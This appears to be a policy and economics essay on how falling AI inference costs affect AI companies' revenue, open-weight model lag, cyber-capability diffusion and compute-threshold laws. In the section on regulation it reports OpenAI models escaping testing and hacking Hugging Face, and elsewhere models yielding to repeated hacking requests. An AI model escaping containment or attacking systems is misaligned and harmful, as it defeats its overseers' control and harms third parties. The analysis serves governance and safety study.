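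Some evidence for this comes from GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's models had the best scores at almost every cost level. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was also among the models with the best score for their cost, but only narrowly and at the cheapest end.

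Epoch AI's result doesn't settle the matter, though, because open-weight models can contribute to the fall in prices as much as OpenAI's models do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed science score with open-weight models fell almost as fast as the price overall.

Tabarrok's argument also gives more reason to expect that customers would stay than that the business would remain profitable. OpenAI kept Luna competitive with cheap Chinese models by cutting its price sharply. Open-weight rivals could therefore greatly reduce profits even if they win few customers.

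*AI Models Are the New Rebar* argues the opposite by analogy with the steel industry. In the 1960s, small mills with much lower capital costs began making rebar, the cheapest grade of steel. The big producers sensibly gave up rebar to focus on products with better margins, but the small mills then started making the better grades too. So far the analogy fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI responded to cheap competition by cutting its own price at the bottom of the market. The analogy may fit Anthropic better if the company keeps relying on expensive models.

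Some rivals can also afford to charge very little. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* says that Nvidia, which is reportedly developing open models, mainly wants to sell more chips and could accept low prices for the models. Anthropic's results so far do not confirm this prediction about its prices.

The evidence on how many American companies use open-weight models is mixed. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record, their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models.

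Both can be true, because a few large adopters can account for a lot of use without much effect on a count of businesses. Ramp may also miss a company that downloads a model and runs it on rented servers, since that looks like an ordinary cloud bill. And an American software company can build a Chinese model into its product without its customers buying anything from China. So 3.6% is probably too low as a measure of how much American businesses depend on open-weight AI, but it makes a mass switch before September unlikely.

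A closed-model company's cheap products can also compete with its expensive ones. In July, before the price cuts, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) showed that for every setting of Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, one of two other OpenAI models, Luna or Sol, offered a better deal.

### Paying for the best model

Kan and colleagues expect AI's value to stay concentrated in a few demanding fields, where customers want the most capable model. They think Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

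Whether the best model is worth its price depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.2, at $26.54 per task, raises the chance of success by five percentage points compared with a nearly free model. If a failure costs $1,000, the improvement is worth $50, which is more than Fable's price. The improvement is worth $5 if a failure costs $100, so the cheap model is the better choice. As the cheap model improves, the difference in success rates shrinks, and a failure must cost more for Fable to be worth the same price.

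Sales to large customers suggest that plenty of such work exists. By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October, 11,900 businesses were each bringing it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The number spending over $1 million a year doubled between February and early April 2026, to more than 1,000. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* interprets this as a sign of pricing power, the ability to charge more than rivals without losing those customers. But growth in large accounts mostly shows strong demand. Anthropic's steady premium in the Ramp data is better evidence of pricing power.

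The heaviest spenders did become more careful in the summer. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and companies began setting cheaper models such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet as the default. The top 1% of spenders, who Roytburg reports provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. One month is not enough to establish a trend, and the group was still spending about $7,200 per employee per month.

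### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue had grown 50% from the second quarter to the third, when OpenAI made its big price cuts. Insiders blame the stall on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and say that customers haven't increased their spending.

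The explanation is a little odd, because GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on GDPx and OpenAI's models offer the best value on that benchmark. But Kan and colleagues also call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. If that is why sales stalled, leading on benchmark scores and value was not enough to keep sales growing.

The revenue measure is misleading after a price cut. OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection based on recent usage. A price cut therefore lowers the figure immediately, but any new business the cut attracts may take months to show up.

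Anthropic charges more and has grown faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tully's figures imply about $1.40 for the first quarter of 2026. Excluding equity compensation and other non-cash charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in the half-year.

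This counts against two predictions. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as partly subsidized and predicted that pressure from investors would end the subsidy. Some heavy users on flat-rate plans may well cost Anthropic more than they pay, but by mid-2026 its customers as a whole were covering its costs. The forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its leading models, is above 70%.

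The other prediction came from Matt Rogers, co-founder of the company Mill. In June he called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue then rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Growth continued but slowed from about 2.5-fold the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and also mentions data retention problems and a possible summer lull.

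None of these results isolates the effect of falling cost. The price of a given level of performance fell for every seller at once, so there is no unaffected company to compare with OpenAI or Anthropic. Model quality, customers' budgets and the sellers' own serving costs also changed in the same months. A company whose costs fall faster than its prices can gain from the trend that hurts its rival. Revenue broken down by type of work would be a better test. If cheap equivalents are driving customers away, sales for tasks that weaker models already do well, such as translation, should fall long before sales for difficult programming. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such figures.

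Falling prices are a more serious risk for a company with fixed bills. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts in Anthropic's filing, and 70% of that, $441 billion, can't be cancelled. That is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. If the cost of performance falls because models need less computation, the same data centers can produce far more answers, and the contracts pay off as long as customers want the extra answers. But if it falls because margins are shrinking, Anthropic will owe the same amount and earn less from each answer.

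### Software firms that build on AI

Falling prices save money for companies that build products on other firms' models. A software company that charges $30 per user per month and spends $6 of it on AI would spend 47 cents after a year at Epoch AI's estimated rate, if its users did the same work at the same level of performance. But its competitors would save as much, so the extra profit would last only until one of them cut its price.

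Users' workloads also rarely stay the same for long. Vercel helps developers build websites and gives them access to Claude. Its token volume grew 59% in July while the average price per token fell 13.6%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Spending therefore rose 37%. A company that resells tokens at a markup benefits from this increase, but one that charged a flat fee would have had a 37% larger AI bill and no additional revenue to cover it.

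Cheaper AI also makes it easier to start a software company or copy an existing product. If copying a complex web interface becomes as cheap as Denain's example implies, the code an established company spent years writing will protect it much less from new competitors.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Writing code was evidently only one of the obstacles, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. The study measures the effect of using AI rather than of its falling price, but it suggests that cheaper coding alone won't produce many successful competitors.

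### Charging per user, per use or per result

Software companies have traditionally charged per user. This pricing works less well for AI because the seller's costs depend on how much work the software does, and because software that does an employee's job can reduce the number of users.

For example, a company might sell an AI system that answers customers' questions. Its client has 100 support staff and sends 12,500 questions a month, of which the AI resolves 10,000. Each attempt costs the seller 10 cents. The seller could charge $50 a month per support employee, 40 cents per attempt or 50 cents per resolved question. Each option brings in $5,000 a month and leaves $3,750 after AI costs. The table shows how much is left when something changes and the prices stay the same.

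| Change | Per user | Per use | Per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,750 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| AI becomes 12.7 times cheaper | $4,902 | $4,902 | $4,902 |
| Client sends twice as many questions | $2,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Client halves its support staff | $1,250 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| AI resolves 60% of questions instead of 80% | $3,750 | $3,750 | $2,500 |

Cheaper AI by itself helps the seller equally under all three pricing methods. Sellers have reason to stop charging per user because use is growing and customers' staffs are shrinking. Falling cost does favor charging per result in one way, because the seller then pays for the AI's failures, which is easier to accept when another attempt costs almost nothing.

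Some sellers switched to charging for use or results before 2026. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charged 99 cents for each question its AI agent resolved. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 it added an option to pay 10 cents per action. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved enterprise customers to metered billing.

A company that charges per result can keep its price well above its computing cost for a while, because clients compare the price with the cost of an employee doing the same job. But any competitor can buy the same cheap models. If clients can switch easily and the competitor's system resolves questions equally well, the price per result will eventually fall with the cost of AI.

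## How fast new abilities become cheap and widely available

A new AI ability spreads in two ways. Providers sell it at a falling price, and developers of open-weight models catch up, so that anyone can download a model that has it. Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold fall per year measures only the price. Open-weight models can lower that price because many companies compete to host them, but prices could fall just as fast without them.

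The difference matters most for dangerous abilities. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, monitor its customers, ban some of them and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can still train the model to refuse, but people with the weights can often undo this easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

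A developer can limit access to a new model for a while. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, so any head start the partners got was short.

### What a $1,000 job costs later

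Suppose a job costs $1,000 when a model can first do it. If the cost falls 47% per quarter, the same job costs about $79 after one year and $6 after two.

The cost probably falls faster at first. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 66% per quarter to 32% over two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's figures, the job costs $27 after a year instead of $79. The table shows how long it takes for the job to fit a given budget.

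| Budget | Wait at a constant 47% per quarter | Wait at 66% slowing to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3 months | 2 months |
| $100 | 11 months | 7 months |
| $10 | 22 months | 16 months |
| $1 | 33 months | 32 months |

Turning a security fix into an attack is a real task that costs about this much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Each working attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. If costs fall at the average rate, such an attack would cost $79 in October 2027.

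That projection could be far off, because Epoch AI's rate comes from exam questions and puzzles, most of which cost cents to answer. If the cost of the attack fell only 4.7-fold a year, the rate in an earlier estimate for software repair, it would still be $213 after one year and $45 after two.

The British tests provide some evidence about longer jobs. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task at list prices, and GLM-5.2, released in June, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall in four months, close to the 2.3-fold fall that Epoch AI's average implies. In a second pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. That is a 45-fold fall, while the average implies only about 3-fold. Two pairs of models can't establish a rate, and tasks that both models always solve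 are likely to be the easier ones, but steep falls evidently aren't confined to exam questions.

### How far behind downloadable models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier on December 3. For each open-weight release, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the weights became public. Scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

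That level of ability took 64 days to become downloadable. In December it was 93 days old, a figure that rises daily until a better open-weight model appears. Some levels take longer than 64 days to become downloadable. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in early June, and no open-weight model matched it until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out almost five months later, unless another one got there first. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, reached 323 only in December, after 175 days.

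Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its own capabilities index from January to May 2026, and later tested models on photos of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* pools about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. For hacking, AISI used 70 separate tasks and a set of simulated networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

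| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Its capabilities index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
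| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models lag the frontier by almost twice as long on private questions as on public ones. If open-weight developers have gained more than closed ones from training on leaked questions, public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier in everyday work.

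The lag can disappear when only one benchmark is considered. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known weaknesses in software, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 came behind both on ExploitBench, where models have to develop working attacks. Barry's six to seven months is more believable than no lag at all. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly judged that the previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

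GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models also depends on the kind of hacking. On the separate tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that they don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

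A gap in scores is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index and a four-month lag, but at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that closed models advance in jumps. A new closed model often scores well above the level that an open-weight model later reaches, and the method still counts the lag only from that closed model's release.

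It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. It has narrowed in hacking, where it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a "perpetual catch-up" in which costs drop sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable work.

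If downloadable models lag by four to seven months, a job that initially cost $1,000 would cost between $100 and $430 from a provider by the time people could download a model able to do it. Buyers therefore get a large part of the first year's saving while the provider can still monitor them.

### Models that run on a home computer

Few people who can download a leading open-weight model can run it on their own hardware. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A high-end gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so most users have to rent a server or buy access from a host, which might notice serious misuse. No such company is involved when someone runs a smaller model on a home graphics card.

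Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI "within a year or less". It lists no newer estimate, but scores on its capabilities index allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of Qwen's size needs less than 20 gigabytes of memory, though compressing it that much may lower its score. Qwen's score is also uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151. The comparison is consistent with a lag of about a year but is too rough to give a more precise figure.

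### How many agents could run at once

Wide access also requires enough chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI agents could run at once on the hardware shipped from 2025 through 2027. They define an agent as one model session that works continuously.

They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model, the result is about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart describes as the upper bound. With frontier models, it is 30 to 170 million. Because agents can work 168 hours a week, 1.9 billion of them would work as many hours as 8 billion people with full-time jobs.

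This is an estimate of capacity, and several of its assumptions make it high. Companies also need chips for training and research, and new data centers may open late. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would lower the upper bound to 380 million. An hour of an agent's work also isn't worth an hour of an employee's work yet. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

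The estimate is too low because it is based only on today's models, and the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. By the end of 2027, the same chips could probably run many more agents as capable as today's best.

Li and Bye estimate AI revenue at $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If prices fell for a year at Epoch AI's average rate, the same work would bring in only $0.2 trillion to $0.4 trillion. To make up the difference, AI companies would have to sell far more work or better work. Li and Bye regard demand as the main uncertainty.

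### Who gains from wider access

Downloadable models can help people whom providers ignore and who couldn't get what they need from a cheaper subscription. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

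Open weights also let ordinary organizations keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Attackers have begun to use open models. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Such cases don't seem to have raised the overall number of attacks. Stewart cites an Epoch AI finding, from October at the latest, that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Claude Fable 5 came out in June. But that is a short period, and incidents often come to light late.

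Defenders can buy the same abilities at the same price. A software company can search its own code for weaknesses before attackers do and, unlike attackers, can fix what it finds. But the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix helps attackers until users install it.

### Testing abilities while they are expensive

Cottier argued in May 2025 that falling costs create a timing problem for anyone who tests AI for dangerous abilities. Reasoning models do better when people spend more on running them, so a tester has to spend heavily to find out what the newest model can do. Cottier thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. A tester who spends less learns mainly about abilities that are already cheap. The newest model's abilities soon become cheap too, and far more people can then use them.

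Suppose a test consists of 100 jobs, the model gets five attempts at each, and each attempt costs $1,000. Testing one model costs $500,000, and testing ten models a year costs $5 million. If costs fall at Epoch AI's average rate, a tester who waits a year pays about $39,000 per model. But by then people have probably been able to download an equally capable model for months, so the result comes too late to be a warning.

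The argument is convincing for long jobs, but the cost of running the model isn't always the main obstacle. One attempt at a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the ten attempts in AISI's usual test cost about $850. Experts had to build the network first, and their time was probably far more expensive. That work doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year, and testers can't wait until a worrying model appears to start it.

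Testing before release would give defenders more time. Raschka notes that AI companies may have private models that reach a given score before they sell one that does. If a developer gave outside testers access two months before release, a lag of four to seven months would become six to nine months of warning. That may be enough for a browser maker to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. It is probably too little for a hospital or a power company to replace old equipment, so organizations like these need to start before the test results arrive.

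## What falling cost means for rules based on computing power

Some laws identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price of running a finished model, which can happen without any change in training. But some advances that make models cheaper to run also let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below a legal threshold.

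### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 20,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in 145 days. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the longer run costs about $140 million.

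For years, training compute was also a good guide to a model's ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that researchers had found regular relationships between compute and performance in many fields.

Testing what a model can do is more direct than measuring the computing power used to train it, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a model can cause harm before its release. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53, a California law, applies to a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

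### The thresholds in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of "systemic risk"; the provider must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, plus a safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
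| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a law of the same kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU and California both count computation beyond the first training run. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The EU includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Neither counts the computation that customers later use to run the model.

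The thresholds mostly determine who has to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies report. The EU's rules are stricter but more flexible about scope. A provider can argue that its model is an exception despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can include a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

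Export controls are a second kind of rule based on computing power. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The 2023 version rates a chip mainly by its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. These controls limit how much computing a country can do, whether for training or inference.

### Which causes of cheaper answers affect training

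| Cause of cheaper answers | Operations needed to train an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Fewer |
| Distilling a large model into a small one | Fewer, if the large model's training doesn't count |
| Training a small model for longer | More |
| Better chips | The same, but each operation costs less |
| Better serving software | About the same |
| Lower profit margins | The same |

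Making a model smaller can raise or lower the number of operations needed to train it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU's threshold. According to the formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model a quarter of that size would need about ten times as much text to predict language equally well. Training it would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would cross the threshold with a model that is no more capable but costs about a quarter as much to run.

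Distillation does the opposite, because the small model may need very little training of its own. On a plain reading of California's definition, the operations that went into the large model don't count toward the small one. This matters mainly when somebody distills another company's model, because if one company trains both, the large model already brings it under the law.

Regulators therefore can't use Epoch AI's 13-fold figure to adjust a training threshold. In the rough breakdown, algorithmic progress accounts for a little under half of the price fall, and some of that progress is in serving models rather than training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a 6-fold yearly fall for training itself, which is a better guide but highly uncertain.

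### More developers qualify, and the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe what happens to a field when training becomes more efficient. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(money))

Both conversions improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

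The improvement makes a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead in absolute terms (the *performance effect*). The table applies the 6-fold estimate to a developer that always trains with 10²⁶ operations and another that always uses 10²⁵. It expresses ability as the number of operations a developer would need today to reach it.

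| | Operations needed for today's 10²⁶-level ability | Ability of the large developer's model | Ability of the small developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

The small developer matches today's leading model after about 15 months, or 25 months if efficiency improves only 3-fold a year. It never crosses the European or Californian threshold. The large developer still has ten times as much computing power, and it will be the first to learn what the next level of ability makes possible.

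Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the companies that spend the most addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Dangerous abilities should appear first in those companies' models and spread later, which gives everyone else time to prepare. They want governments to use that time to collect information from the leading companies and build defenses. They also want governments to act early on abilities that favor attackers, such as some in biotechnology, where a better model may not protect against a worse one.

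Two of their qualifications affect how long the period lasts. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, so small developers may improve more slowly than assumed in the table. But a company that publishes its model's weights removes the training barrier for everyone at once. By most estimates, open-weight models already trail the leaders by only months.

The model also shows why a fixed threshold can cover too many developers and too few at the same time. As chips improve, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the $140 million run will cost about $42 million after three years. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick warns of "scope creep" as more models cross the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers who stay well below the threshold build models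 with the abilities that worried lawmakers.

### Ord on computation after training

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that training thresholds also weaken when developers get more performance out of inference. A training threshold works best if a model's ability is mostly settled when training ends. If users can raise that ability by paying for longer reasoning or more attempts, a model just below the threshold may match one well above it that uses less inference. A regulator who looks only at the training run can't know how much inference people will buy later.

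Ord distinguished this from inference during training, such as when a model generates thousands of solutions and learns from the good ones. The European and Californian laws count at least some of those operations. The harder case is computation by customers after release. Ord later analyzed the steep rise in o1's mathematics score with longer reasoning, which suggests how much this computation can matter.

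High running costs provide some protection at first, because someone who steals or downloads a model's weights gets less out of them if each difficult job needs a lot of computing. The price of inference therefore matters to training rules. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, and the attacker can tell automatically whether it worked. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, a year later $1,000 buys about 13 attempts at the same level of ability. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%.

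Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at whatever it doesn't understand, so 49% is too high. But more attempts do raise the chance of success, and a threshold on training operations can't measure that increase.

### Leading models under the threshold

Kaplan supplied the best test of the 10²⁶ threshold so far in December 2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

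Under California's definition, those Claude models aren't frontier models. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single training run above the threshold is enough and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, thinks Claude Fable 5 may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But the law requires a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A rival company with equally efficient training could release a leading model without one, and if none of its training runs passed 10²⁶ operations, the law wouldn't apply to the company.

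The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations looks safer for now, because a model can use considerably less than 10²⁶ and still be well above 10²⁵. But Kaplan gave no lower bound, so some of these models could be close to the EU's threshold too.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check the count. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models were below 10²⁶. An error of that size is large enough to change whether a legal duty applies. A regulator could settle the question if it had access to the company's records, which journalists and competitors don't have.

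The implications are larger for export controls and international agreements. The commenter backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal in which countries would share advances in algorithms and monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computing power than people assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

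Nesov replies that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair correction, but if efficiency tripled again each year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ in about two years, and 20,000 H100s could then meet it in two weeks.

A country under export controls would still need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting how much AI a country can use and how fast it can improve than to keeping it from ever training a model of a given ability. But a chip rating based on arithmetic speed is incomplete even for setting those limits. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents has grown much faster than raw computing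 capacity, which suggests that memory and communication between chips deserve as much attention as arithmetic speed.

### A first filter that needs updating

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests and other evidence should determine whether those models need restrictions. Defenders of these thresholds mostly don't present them as a measure of danger.

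A filter should let few dangerous models through, even if it also catches some harmless ones. That favors a low threshold if the duties it triggers are light, as they are in California. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers who meet only the compute threshold have to publish a high-level report, and the law sets no particular safety standards even for larger developers. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore place little burden on most of the additional developers, and would probably bring many of the Claude models below 10²⁶ back above the threshold.

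The other common defense is that lawmakers can move the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two criteria favor measuring computing power over almost any alternative.

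However, the department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature has to pass them. With a 6-fold fall each year, the threshold would be six times too high for a fixed level of ability by the next annual review. The European Commission can act faster because it can itself amend the AI Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the rule is for. A regulator concerned with the frontier might raise it as more companies reach 10²⁶. To cover a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. California's review addresses the frontier, because it is meant to keep the definition matched to the most advanced models. But in the findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers also warned that models from smaller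 companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Counting something else

A law can set its threshold on money, operations or performance. Pilz and colleagues link these measures through two conversions, from money to operations and from operations to performance. Getting more operations per dollar undermines thresholds set on money, while getting more performance per operation undermines those set on either money or operations.

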